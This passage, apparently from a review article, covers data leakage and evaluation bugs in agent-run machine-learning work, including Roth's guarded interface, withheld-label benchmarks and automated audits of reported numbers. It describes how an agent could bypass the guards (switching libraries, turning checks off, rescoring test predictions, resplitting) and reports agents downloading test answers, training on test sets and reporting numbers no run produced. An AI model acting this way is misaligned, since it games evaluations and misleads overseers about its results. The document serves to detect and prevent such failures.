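```

It runs without a warning. If the programmer reports the higher score, the result has multi-test leakage. The same comparison in Roth's interface looks like this:

```
parts = ml.split(table, target="y", seed=1)
for name in ["logistic", "rf"]:
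    model = ml.fit(parts.train, "y", algorithm=name, seed=1)
    print(ml.assess(model, test=parts.test))
```

The first time through the loop, the program prints the logistic regression's test score, and the registry marks the test set as used. The second time, the program trains the random forest, but the call to `assess` fails with a `PartitionError`. If the programmer had written `evaluate` instead of `assess`, the interface would have rejected the test data the first time.

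In the correct version, the loop calls `evaluate` on the validation set. The program then retrains the better model on the training and validation rows together and assesses it once.

### What the interface lets through

Roth promises this protection only if a program uses just the eight operations, splits the data once, stays in one session and doesn't alter features before the split. The interface misses several leaks in programs that don't meet these conditions.

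The most serious gap is that `split` accepts any table. A program can compute a feature from the labels of all the rows, add it to the table and split the table without an error. Roth lists feature selection before the split among the workflows that the interface rejects, but the interface seems to reject it only if the program skips `split` and passes the selected columns straight to `fit`. The random-data program selects its columns with scikit-learn and splits the table afterwards. By Roth's account of the gap, `split` would accept and register that table.

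The error message could even lead an agent into this leak. When a program tries to train on an unregistered table, the user gets a message to split the data first. An agent that has already selected features using the whole table could split it without redoing the selection, and the next attempt would run.

The registry also lasts only until Python restarts, so a new session can assess the same test set again. Even within one session, a program can split the same table with a different random seed and get a test set with a new fingerprint. An agent could do this ten times and report the best result. With 400 test rows and a true accuracy of 80%, that result would overstate accuracy by roughly three points.

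The interface also can't detect contamination in the raw data. If a column restates the answer under another name, every operation accepts it. Special versions of `split` offer some protection for dated or grouped data by keeping later rows out of the training set or keeping all of a patient's rows together. bioLeak, the R package that Korkmaz tested, also supports data whose rows share subjects, batches, studies or times. With either package, someone first has to recognise that the rows are related.

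The interface deliberately allows programs to reuse the validation set. It counts how often a program evaluates models on that set but never blocks these evaluations. Roth notes that the count overstates the problem when the candidate models' scores are strongly correlated.

No study has yet shown that people make fewer errors with this interface. Roth proposes comparing leakage rates in code that students write with it and with scikit-learn, and acknowledges that the rules could be correct but make no practical difference. Roth also predicts that the interface will help language models as much as people, but this is also untested.

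### When an agent can use another library

An agent that gets a `PartitionError` may treat it like any other bug and look for code that runs. The easiest fix may be to switch to scikit-learn, which Roth's interface can't prevent. The agent can also turn off all the checks with one setting, `config(guards="off")`. Roth intends this opt-out to be visible, and a simple text search would find it.

A less conspicuous evasion is to score models on the test data without calling `assess`. `predict` accepts test data any number of times, and the test table must contain the labels for `assess` to work, so a program can get each model's predictions and compute the scores with scikit-learn. Roth's guarantee does not cover this, since the program no longer uses only the eight operations, but it takes just one extra line of code.

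Whoever runs the agent could easily set up an automatic check that rejects any script importing another machine-learning library. But Roth's interface covers only supervised learning on tables, so the rule would exclude much of the work that agents do with text and images. Even with this rule, the agent's code would run in the same process as the registry and the test labels, so a determined agent could read or change them. The interface is therefore better at preventing mistakes than deliberate workarounds.

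### Keeping the test labels elsewhere

A stronger barrier is to keep the test labels out of the agent's environment. The agent receives the test rows without labels and submits its predictions, and a separate program scores them. This works with any library.

| Leak | Roth's interface, if the program uses nothing else | Withheld test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test labels | Prevented | Prevented, unless the agent finds the labels elsewhere |
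| Choosing models by test score | Prevented for a single split | Prevented if the agent sees no scores until the end |
| Scaling with test rows | Prevented | Still possible |
| Illegitimate features | Still possible | Still possible |
| Related rows in training and test sets | Prevented if someone chooses the right split | Prevented if the organisers choose the right split |
| Overfitting to validation data | Still possible | Still possible, but the final score is unaffected |

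If the server returns a test score after every submission, the agent can again choose models by test score. Roth mentions Thresholdout, a 2015 method that allows repeated use of a test set but limits how much information the answers reveal.

MLE-bench, the benchmark of past Kaggle competitions, withholds labels in this way. While working, agents can use a server that checks the format of their submission. Kaggle doesn't publish the answers for its own test sets, so the benchmark's scripts split each competition's public training data into new training and test sets. The answers to the new test sets are therefore public, and an agent with unrestricted internet access might find them.

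The maintainers also list four competitions in which the files given to the agent contain answers. In one, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, and a column with the giver's username reveals the outcome. In the other three, extra files supplied with the test data reveal the labels or make a near-perfect score trivial to get. A fifth competition, on speech recognition, has group leakage because the same speakers can appear in the training and test sets. The maintainers postponed the corrections to a second version so that existing results would stay comparable.

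A high score doesn't show whether an agent used such a leak. In one of these competitions, which involves locating smartphones, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent ranked above only 9% of human entries after 72 hours, so either it overlooked the leaked information or the researchers had removed it. In another, which involves finding structures in kidney images, it ranked above about 99%, which could be due to a good model or a leak.

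Withholding labels from an agent also doesn't withhold them from its developer, who prepares the data and can run the grading program on any submission. In an early-2026 version of the leaderboard, the top two entries, which won medals in 77.8% and 62.7% of attempts, are marked for known leakage. The best unmarked entry won medals in 61.3%. The maintainers add the mark when developers disclose that their agent uses leaked test labels, so an unmarked entry could still have used them.

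Agents can find labels elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tried their agent on 20 research tasks from the AIRS-Bench benchmark. It beat the best published result on 11, but when the researchers read the code, they found only six of these results clean. On a task with questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from the internet and built a table that matched test questions to their answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with the published best of 0.78. On a task about resolving pronouns, it trained on a public "validation" set that was the benchmark's test set.

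The other three cases are less clear-cut. On a programming task, the agent started from a public model that had probably seen the test problems in training. On two tasks about comparing sentences, it used models that other developers had trained for nearly the same purpose. Blocking dataset downloads would have prevented the first two cases but not these three, because the agent needs public models for legitimate work and those models' training data may include the test set.

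### The gap between validation and test scores

An agent that can't see test scores has to choose among its programs by validation score, and it may overfit the validation rows. This overfitting no longer inflates the reported result, because the test labels are withheld, but it can still make the result worse than necessary.

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm this does. They ran agents for 24 hours on 22 of the easier competitions in MLE-bench and counted how often the final program would have won a medal. Their baseline was AIDE, which always tries to improve its best program so far. Judged by its validation scores, AIDE kept improving throughout the run, but its true medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly.

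Toledo and colleagues then gave the agents forbidden information to see what they were missing. When the agents searched by validation score as usual but the researchers picked the final program by test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. When the agents used test scores throughout the search as well, the gain over normal practice depended on the search method:

| Search method | Gain in medal rate (percentage points) |
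|---|---|
| Tree search, which sometimes explores weaker programs | 9.4 |
| Evolutionary search, which can combine programs | 12.4 |
| Always improving the best program | 15 |
| Always improving the best program (AIDE) | 16.6 |

For the first two methods, picking the final program by test score closed the whole gap. The agents had already written better programs but failed to choose them.

Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting, but the figures probably overstate it. Picking the best of many programs by test score is itself multi-test leakage. Some of those programs would have won medals through luck on the test rows, so the medal rate would have risen even with no overfitting in the validation scores. The same bias affects their finding that submitting the top three programs by validation score, and counting only the best result, added about ten points.

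Newer measurements suggest that inconsistent scoring was a larger problem than overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, found that agents kept improving once the data split was fixed and programs were scored outside the agents' environment. The researchers used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring programs during the search and 10% for choosing the final one. The agents saw only their scores on the search set.

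Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested for overfitting by comparing final programs chosen on the search set with ones chosen on the untouched 10% of rows. If the agent had overfitted the search set, choosing on the untouched rows should have produced clearly better programs, but it would have gained only about four percentile points, some of which would be luck. This agrees with Bertran and colleagues' finding that validation scores stayed close to held-out scores in ordinary work. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

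Scoring outside the agent's environment also prevents errors in the agent's own scoring code. In one competition, an agent stored the correct answers as text but configured scikit-learn's scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that uses such a score to compare programs will rank that program as the best for the rest of the run.

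The arrangement prevents the agent from training on a fifth of the labelled data, and someone has to prepare the sets for each task. Hambardzumyan and colleagues divided the rows at random, which would make the search scores too high on data with several rows per patient. They suggest that an agent could prepare the sets in future, but it could introduce leaks when doing so.

Benchmarks have begun to measure this gap directly. AutoResearchExam, by Bespoke Labs, gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 research tasks. The agents try to improve a validation score, while a hidden test score measures how quickly they make real progress.

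## How are evaluation bugs other than leakage detected?

A program can find many of these bugs by comparing a reported score with files saved during the experiment, such as predictions, row numbers and logs. The checks need only a few lines of code if the agent saves its prediction for every test row.

Recomputing a result can't show whether the metric suits the task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a task that called for a prediction error. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 instead reported how the adoption of digital technology differed between small companies of different sizes. Its calculations were correct, so a program that recomputed them would have found nothing wrong.

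### Metrics computed or averaged wrongly

Deep-learning programs usually score the test rows in batches and then combine the results:

```
scores = [accuracy(model(x), y) for x, y in test_batches]
print(sum(scores) / len(scores))
```

Suppose a program splits 130 test rows into batches of 64 and averages the batch accuracies. The last batch has only two rows but counts for a third of the average. If the model gets 48 rows right in each full batch and both rows right in the last, the program prints 83.3%, although the true accuracy is 98 out of 130, or 75.4%. *XCTFormer* (2026), a paper on time-series models, describes this bias and avoids it by weighting each batch by its size.

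The cheapest check is to recompute the metric from the saved predictions, using all the rows at once:

```
assert preds.shape == labels.shape
assert abs((preds == labels).mean() - reported) < 0.001
```

The first line prevents another common mistake, comparing arrays of different shapes. If the predictions form a column of 100 rows and the labels form a flat list of 100, Python's NumPy library compares every prediction with every label. A perfect model would then score 50% if there were two equally common labels. The second line allows for rounding, because testing decimals for exact equality is unreliable. Samsonau's checker found this mistake in published code.

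A check on a score should not reuse the function that computed it, because a bug in that function would produce the same wrong score again. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a function in a Hugging Face library that is supposed to compute intersection over union, a standard measure for image segmentation, but computes recall instead, without raising an error. If a model marks every pixel as tumour and tumours cover 5% of the image, its recall for tumours is 1, but its intersection over union is 0.05.

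Zhao and colleagues sorted 16,560 issues that users reported in 57 software packages for evaluating models, and attributed 8.3% to scoring errors. That share is probably too low, because users can't report errors they don't notice.

The checker also needs the exact definition of the metric. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) examines a benchmark for identifying molecules and finds that differences in how researchers compute its metrics can change the ranking of models, even if the predictions stay the same.

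*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) proposes that conference reviewers rerun the scoring code on result files supplied by the authors. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. A program can do this for many experiments. In *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI*, Hashimoto and Tomai (2026) recomputed scores from saved predictions when they checked 100 analyses by agents, and accepted differences of up to 0.005. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that recomputing doesn't protect against forged predictions.

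### Scores on part of the test set

A single setting can make a program skip test rows:

```
test_batches = DataLoader(test_set, batch_size=512, drop_last=True)
```

With 1,000 test rows, this line discards the incomplete second batch, so the program scores only 512 rows. According to *XCTFormer*, many older papers used this setting to avoid the averaging problem. Agents have also shortened datasets to save time without saying so in their papers.

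The cheapest check is to count the predictions:

```
assert len(preds) == 1000
```

Comparing the row identifiers, or a fingerprint of the labels, with the official test file will reveal that an agent has replaced the dataset with a generated one of the same size, which a row count would miss.

When only the published scores are available, a reader can still check whether they are possible for the stated test set. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) explains how, and *mlscorecheck* (2023) presents software that does this. If a test set has 100 positive cases and 1,000 negative ones, recall must be a whole number of hundredths, so a reported recall of 0.845 is impossible. The software searches for numbers of correctly classified positive and negative cases that would produce all the reported scores. In the published example, such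 numbers exist, but there are none if the accuracy is changed slightly to 0.8474 or if 110 positive cases are assumed.

A contradiction proves that the scores or the description of the experiment is wrong. Finding no contradiction is weaker evidence that they are right, especially for large test sets. With 1,100 test rows, accuracy can take only 1,101 values, so about one in nine four-decimal figures is possible, whereas with 100,000 rows every four-decimal figure is possible.

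### Models left in training mode

Some parts of a neural network behave differently during training. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units, and batch normalisation rescales each row using the other rows in its batch. A program that uses the PyTorch library should turn off this behaviour with `model.eval()` before scoring, but it is easy to forget:

```
with torch.no_grad():
    preds = model(x_test)    # model.eval() is missing
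```

The first line saves memory but doesn't turn off dropout. The cheapest check is to put `assert not model.training` before the scoring step.

The switch has no effect on some models, so it is also worth testing how the model behaves. A checker can score the same rows twice and check that the results are identical. It can also replace one row in a batch and check that the predictions for the other rows stay the same.

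*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a library of 18 quick tests for PyTorch models, including these two. The second test exposed a bug in the public image model GCViT that made its predictions for one image depend on the other images in the batch. But the library switches the model to evaluation mode before running either test, so it can detect a model that does not respond to the switch, but not a script that omits it.

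Gwardys also inserted bugs into 191 models of types not used to develop the library, and the library detected 78% of the bugs. Real bugs are more varied, and the library could test for only three of 28 PyTorch bugs that other researchers had collected from Stack Overflow.

### The wrong file or split

A program can also score the wrong predictions, or score them against the wrong labels:

```
preds = np.load("results/preds.npy")              # from an earlier run
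labels = pd.read_csv("data/valid.csv")["label"]   # should be test.csv
```

If the two files have the same number of rows, this code runs without an error. A checker can compare a fingerprint of the labels with that of the official test labels, and reject any result file that already existed when the run began. Listing the existing files and their fingerprints before the run is safer than relying on dates, because copying an old file can give it a new date.

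*RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published results, gives similar instructions to an auditing agent. The auditor must treat a result file that the run never regenerated as stale, check which answer key the agent used, and recompute the metric from stored predictions if this takes little computation. It must also find the relevant table in the original paper and confirm the dataset, split and metric before looking at the agent's results, because otherwise it might verify whichever number looked best.

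### Numbers that no run produced

Agents often write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that lets them define a number once and use it throughout the text:

```
\newcommand{\TestRMSE}{0.0412}
```

Nothing in this line connects the number to an experiment. The cheapest check compares it with a particular entry in a particular log:

```
assert float(macros["TestRMSE"]) == round(log["metrics"]["rmse"], 4)
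```

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, reproduces a script of this kind that an agent wrote to check its own paper. Such a script relies on its list of log entries being correct. If the agent picks the wrong entry for both the paper and the script, the check will still pass.

A simpler approach is to search the agent's files for each number, but this misses most errors. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 211 numbers by hand in papers that agents had written for the same benchmark, and found no proper support for 53 of them. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, run or statistic. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error, and another reported a baseline result as the new method's. A search for the value alone would have accepted 50 of the 53.

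Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the result files. It also tries up to ten slightly different values and certifies the reported number only if it matches better than all of them. One paper reported 0.1000 as a result, and the value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't certify the number.

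Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 (92%) were correct. After adjusting for how Alfaqeeh and colleagues chose their sample, it certified only about a quarter of all the reported numbers. Most of the uncertified numbers were also correct, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a number but not evidence that it is wrong.

A number can also come from the right file but be described wrongly. Hashimoto and Tomai found a case in which agents had labelled program-generated values as "experimental".

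### Errors repeated in every file

Tracing a number to a log can't show that the log itself is wrong. Zhaohe Dong measured how much this matters in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (November 2026), which contains three preregistered studies of automated auditing in science, covering reported results, data and scientific code. Dong set out the hypotheses and methods before running the models. In each study, GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed work based on programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 or on public data.

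The evidence is limited. Dong is an independent researcher working alone, the files were small, and Dong inserted the faults in two of the three studies. Dong also used models rather than people to judge whether the reviewer's findings were sound.

The first study used 74 correct programs that each produced a number or a short list of numbers. Dong packaged each program with a run log, a results file and a short report that cited a source for every number, then made a faulty copy of each. In 49 copies, the files disagreed, for instance because the report had two digits swapped or gave a value from another test case. In the other 25, the log, results and report all contained the same wrong value, which was off by 5% or by a factor of 1,000.

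Number tracing caught all 49 inconsistencies and none of the 25 consistent errors. The model reviewer read each package four times and caught 23 of the 25, usually by working out the result from the code. In one case, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should be 1, while the report gave 1,000. It gave a sound reason for 21 of the 23 and relied on wrong calculations for the other two. Its results on the 49 inconsistencies don't show what it could find alone, because its prompt included the findings from number tracing.

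The reviewer also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages, whereas number tracing flagged none. Dong read the 12 flags and found that eight pointed to real mistakes, such as reports that listed an input file the program hadn't used, and four were false alarms. The "clean" examples in other tests of model reviewers may also contain mistakes, and researchers can't be sure they don't without reading the flags.

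Rerunning the programs and comparing the output with the report caught 70 of the 74 faults, including consistent ones. It missed four because NumPy's default comparison ignores very small differences. If the correct output is 10⁻¹², a value 1,000 times too large still passes. Rerunning is practical for short programs like these, but not for a model that takes days to train. Recomputing the metric from saved predictions takes much less compute but doesn't show that the predictions came from the stated model.

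### Faults in the data

Dong's second study used 280 tables of 120 rows each, drawn from four physical-science datasets on subjects such as concrete and superconductors. Every table came with a description of its columns and their units. Half the tables had one of seven faults, with 20 tables for each fault.

Before creating the tables, Dong wrote a validator based on the descriptions. This fixed program checked for values outside the stated range, impossible negative values, duplicated rows, placeholders such as −999, and measurements rounded to whole numbers.

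| Method | Faulty tables flagged, out of 140 | Clean tables flagged, out of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 | 0 |
| Model reviewer, four readings | 65 | 4 |
| Either | 112 | 4 |

The validator caught all 80 tables with the four faults it was designed to find: negative values, duplicates, placeholders and rounding. It caught only 12 of the 40 tables in which Dong had mixed two units in one column or swapped two columns. The reviewer flagged 20 of the other 28. One of these gave three atoms an average radius of 1.6 picometres because Dong had converted the value to ångströms, a unit 100 times larger. The reviewer noticed that the average could not be that small when the atoms' radii differed by up to 135 picometres.

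In the last 20 tables, Dong shuffled the target values among 30% of the rows. Neither the validator nor the reviewer flagged any of these tables. The reviewer also missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which one line of code can find.

The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables. In at least 48 cases, its output included a plainly false statement about the table, such as the wrong number of rows.

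### Why rules and models miss different faults

A fixed rule can compare every row with every other row, or every number in a report with its source, and it is as accurate on the last comparison as on the first. But if the log, results and report all contain the same wrong value, the rule can't detect the error because it has no other value to compare them with. Similarly, the validator missed many unit errors because the wrong values were still within its allowed range.

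A model reviewer can infer what a value should be from the code or from general knowledge, such as the size of atoms. It is less reliable when the evidence is spread over many rows. A duplicated row looks normal by itself, and so does a row with a shuffled target, because shuffling changes only the relationship between the columns. A program that fitted a model to the table and looked for unusually large errors might detect the shuffling, but Dong didn't test one.

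Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similar difference when they gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their human annotators. Across the 211 numbers, the model accepted 95% of those with proper support, while their checker certified 49%. But the model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, and the checker accepted seven. The model often missed cases where a real value belonged to a different result.

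Using both methods gave the most reliable answers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this on numbers they had not used to tune the checker, and 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were correct. They recommend letting the checker certify what it can and using a model to sort the rest for human review.

### Telling the reviewer what to check

In the third study, Dong tested the reviewer on scientific code that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, so the faults were the model's own mistakes. The problems came from SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps and provides tests written by scientists for each step. Dong used 81 programs that failed their tests and 150 that passed, and didn't show the reviewer the tests.

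At first, the prompt presented the whole research problem as the task, and the reviewer sometimes objected that a program solved only one step, although that was all it was meant to do. In a second version, used on the same programs, Dong named the function for that step as the deliverable and marked the rest of the problem as background. The last column of the table shows what share of the flags would be right if one program in ten were defective.

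| Task in the prompt | Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% | 12% |
| One step | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% | 18% |
| One step | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% | 26% |

When the reviewer read a program eight times, an objection in any reading counted as a flag. Naming the exact deliverable almost halved the flags on correct code, but the reviewer also caught fewer defective programs. The drop in false alarms is well supported, but the drop in recall is less certain (one of Dong's tests gave p = 0.0625). Reading a program once instead of eight times reduced false alarms further and lowered recall by another 11 points.

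These rates depend on SciCode's tests, which are imperfect. Dong cites an expert audit that found tests rejecting correct solutions, so some "defective" programs may be correct. Some flags on "correct" programs pointed to real differences between the code and the step's description.

### Differences between a paper and its code

A score can also mislead if the code works but does something different from what the paper describes. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies of this kind from reproducibility studies and GitHub issues. In one, the code restricted two of a model's internal values to between 0 and 1, a step missing from the paper's formula. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also had GPT-5 alter the code of published projects to create 543 artificial discrepancies.

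Researchers gave 22 language models research papers with their code and asked for a list of discrepancies between the two. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. The models did worst when the code contained an important step that the paper left out. A model can check each statement in the paper against the code, but the code also contains many details that no paper would mention, and the model has to judge which matter. Longer inputs also lowered the detection rate.

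The models' reports were fairly reliable. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the reports that matched no known discrepancy, and found that 94% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% of those from GPT-5 were correct. But the benchmark excludes ordinary bugs, so it doesn't measure how well models find errors such as a wrongly averaged metric that the paper never describes.

To find these discrepancies, *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used some agents to look for a paper's statements in its code and others to look for important parts of the code in the paper. With GPT-5.4, this found 80.4% of the real discrepancies, compared with 58.7% when a single agent did all the work. The 80.4% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 46.7%, because *Dude* used a newer model to find discrepancies and also changed the language model that decided which answers matched.

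Simply adding agents that start from the code produced many trivial reports and reduced precision from 92% to 74%. Liu and colleagues raised precision to 94% by filtering out unimportant details and having the agents recheck unclear statements against the paper. On 20 recent conference papers, their system reported 45 valid discrepancies and three invalid ones, but the number it missed is unknown.

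## Which leaks need a human judgement about the task?

A detector can find illegitimate features, temporal leakage, group leakage and sampling bias only after someone has stated what the score is supposed to mean. These faults depend on that claim as well as the code, so the same code can be right for one claim and wrong for another.

### When is a feature legitimate?

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage in terms of what information is legitimately available to the model. To decide what is legitimate, Kaufman and co-authors start by defining the model's goal explicitly. In practice, this means asking whether the people who need the prediction would have the input at the time, and whether they would still need the prediction once they had the input.

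"Leakage in Data Mining: Formulation, Detection, and Avoidance" begins its advice for avoiding leakage with how the modeller manages the data, and offers separate detection methods for modellers who had no control over how the data was collected. Most agents are in that position because they receive a finished table.

In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (2021), Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos criticised a model by Ye and colleagues that used health records to predict who would develop high blood pressure within a year. The model had an AUC of 0.870, and Ye and colleagues followed good practice by testing it on records from the following year. But five of its six most important inputs were common blood-pressure drugs, such as lisinopril and losartan. Many people who take these drugs already have high blood pressure, even if their record doesn't include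 the diagnosis.

If a hospital wants to find patients whose records lack a diagnosis, the drugs are legitimate inputs and 0.870 may be a fair score, but the drugs are not legitimate inputs if the hospital wants to warn healthy people. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues accept that such a model would work in a prediction contest, but point out that a doctor could infer the condition from a prescription alone. They didn't rerun the model without the drugs, so it is unclear how much the score depended on those inputs.

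They did measure the effect in their own example, a model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. One input was whether the patient was on a mechanical ventilator. Removing that input lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision from 0.49 to 0.17. The drop alone doesn't prove leakage, because removing any useful feature lowers the score. The evidence of leakage is the medical fact that doctors usually put patients on a ventilator after admitting them to intensive care.

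No statistical method can identify leakage in a column already stored in the data, because a strong legitimate predictor and a column that gives away the answer can have the same statistical relationship with the outcome. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues conclude that this holds for all data leakage, but that is too broad, since shuffling the labels can expose feature selection done before the split.

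An implausibly high score can still prompt someone to look for a leak. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, describes early models that performed almost perfectly until the researchers removed two administrative variables recorded after the outcome. A program could also flag such scores if someone set a threshold for implausibility beforehand. This check would probably have missed the leak in the ventilator example, since an AUC of 0.76 looks unremarkable.

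An input can be illegitimate even if it is available in time. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a set of reporting standards for machine learning in science, describes a sepsis prediction model that the company Epic released in hospitals across the United States. One input was whether the patient had a prescription for antibiotics, which doctors typically write after diagnosing sepsis. If a hospital updates the prediction during a patient's stay, the prescription may already be in the record, and a check on dates would accept it. But a warning that depends on the doctor having already started treatment is of little use.

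Images pose a similar problem, and they have no column names to inspect. DataEval's documentation describes pictures from a targeting system whose display draws markers on the scene, usually after an operator has found a target. A model can learn to recognise the markers instead of the target. A person who knows how the pictures were made can spot this risk more easily than a program that has only the pixels and labels.

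### New patients or new images of the same patients?

Kapoor and Narayanan's example of group leakage comes from research on predicting gene mutations from microscope slides of lung tumours. The program put each slide in only one of the training, validation and test sets. But many patients had several slides, often from neighbouring parts of the same tumour.

Other researchers reran the published code on slides from 438 patients. Of the 98 patients in the test set, 52 also had slides in the training set. For almost every gene, the model did much better on these 52 patients than on the other 46. When the researchers kept all of each patient's slides in the same set, the test scores were close to those for the 46 patients.

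Kapoor and Narayanan don't count related rows in the training and test sets as leakage if the claim is about data related in the same way. Splitting by slide is correct if a laboratory has tested some slides from every tumour and wants to predict the results for the rest, but wrong if it wants to predict mutations in a new patient.

A checker can't choose between these claims, but it can show how much the choice matters. Once someone identifies the patient column, the checker can score the model separately on test patients who also appear in training and on those who don't. This requires no retraining, but it needs enough patients who appear only in the test set. A random split may leave almost none if each patient has many rows.

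### Cases missing from the test set

The autism example comes from an attempt to shorten a standard assessment. A trained examiner observes a child for 30 to 45 minutes and scores 29 items. A fixed formula then sorts the child into one of three groups: autism, the milder "autism spectrum", or neither. The researchers left out the middle group because it had too few cases. They reported that a model using only eight items could separate the other two almost perfectly.

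Another team tested this on a larger collection with 858 children in the autism group, 73 in the middle group and 102 in neither. They measured the model's accuracy on children on the spectrum and its accuracy on the others, then averaged the two.

| Items used | Without the middle group | With the middle group |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 99% | 90% |
| The proposed eight | 94% | 83% |

The higher figures are valid only if the claim is about clear-cut cases rather than every child who comes to a clinic. Kapoor and colleagues cite a similar effect in research on how far social media posts spread, where the predictability of a post's success depends heavily on the minimum popularity required to enter the dataset.

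A program can find a warning sign here because the researchers used the label to choose which rows to remove. A clinic couldn't exclude the middle group this way, since it doesn't know which children belong to that group before assessing them. A checker could list every step that removes test rows, with the columns it uses and the number of rows it removes. The tool by Yang and colleagues ignores such steps.

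A second question is whether the label is suitable, since the formula calculates it from the same items that the model receives. The label is fine if the aim is to reproduce the formula with fewer items, but reproducing the formula doesn't show that the model can diagnose autism, because clinicians also use other evidence. Using fewer items also didn't save any time, because examiners can score them reliably only after the whole session.

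### What someone has to supply

The table lists Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage, plus multi-test leakage. Each entry describes what a check could flag if someone supplied the information in the last column, but existing tools don't perform all of these checks.

| Leak | Static analysis can flag | A dynamic check can flag | Someone must first supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test set | A model scored only on its training data | Identical training and evaluation rows | Which score supports the claim |
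| Preprocessing on training and test rows | A known function that combines or copies rows before the split | Training data that changes when test rows change | Which rows are test rows |
| Feature selection on training and test rows | A known selection function before the split | Scores above chance after shuffling the labels | Which rows are test rows |
| Duplicates | Code that copies rows before the split | Equal or very similar rows in both sets | How similar two rows must be to count as copies |
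| Illegitimate features | A column missing from the approved list | Values that became available too late | The moment of prediction, when each input becomes available, and the purpose |
| Temporal leakage | A random split of dated rows, or code that reads later rows | Outputs that change when future data changes | Which dates matter, and whether the claim is about the future |
| Group leakage | A split that ignores the group column | The same person or other unit in both sets | The unit the claim generalises to, and the column that identifies it |
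| Sampling bias | Steps that remove rows | Differences between the test set and known figures for the population | The target population |
| Multi-test leakage | Repeated evaluations in one program | Repeated evaluations across all runs | Which data is the test set, and how often the agent may use it |

For preprocessing, feature selection and multi-test leakage, a person mainly has to identify the test set and decide how it may be used. To judge illegitimate features, temporal leakage, group leakage and sampling bias, a person must know how the data was produced and how someone will use the result.

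Even when a study has no test set, whether that is an error can depend on what the study claims. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes. Of these, 45 reported only how well the model fitted the patients used to build it. That measure of fit can describe those patients, but it isn't evidence that the model predicts outcomes for anyone else.

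### An example: predicting hospital readmission

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to predict which patients will return within 30 days of going home, so that nurses can phone those at highest risk. The data has one row for each stay from 2023 to 2025. Before the agent starts, someone at the hospital writes these declarations:

```
predict_at:      time of discharge
outcome:         unplanned return within 30 days
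claim_is_about:  future stays, including those of returning patients
population:      adults who leave this hospital alive
columns_allowed: age, ward, length_of_stay, lab_results, earlier_stays
test_set:        stays ending in 2025, one evaluation
```

The moment of prediction gives the checker a cutoff for every row. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) presents LEAP, a procedure for testing early predictions of students' results. LEAP enforces such a cutoff by removing all later records before it joins or summarises any tables. It also logs the latest timestamp among the records used to compute each group of features, and stops the run if that timestamp is past the cutoff.

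Suppose the agent tries to compute `earlier_stays` by counting each patient's rows:

```
stays.groupby("patient_id").size()
```

This counts later stays too. A patient who went home on 3 March and returned on 15 March has a count of 2 in the row for the first stay, while a patient with a count of 1 never came back. The feature therefore reveals many of the answers. LEAP's check would stop the run, because the count for 3 March uses a record from 15 March. If the program removed the later records first, the count would be 1.

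A checker can also search for such errors automatically. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, uses property-based testing, in which software generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. The rule here is that features must reflect only information available at the time. The tests found defects that reviewers had missed.

The cutoff alone doesn't determine whether a discharge code, which records the patient's diagnosis for billing, is known in time. Suppose the table dates each code to the day of discharge, 3 March, but clerks choose the code from the doctor's notes and enter it on 6 March. A check that uses the table's date would accept the code, and one that uses the entry time would reject it. If the table contains only the discharge date, someone has to ask the clerks when they enter the codes. In its strict setting, LEAP leaves out any field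 whose timestamps don't establish when it became available, unless someone states an assumption.

The answer also depends on when the nurses phone. If they call a week after discharge, the hospital could make the prediction that day, and a code entered on 6 March would be legitimate. The evaluation would then have to leave out patients who had returned during the first week.

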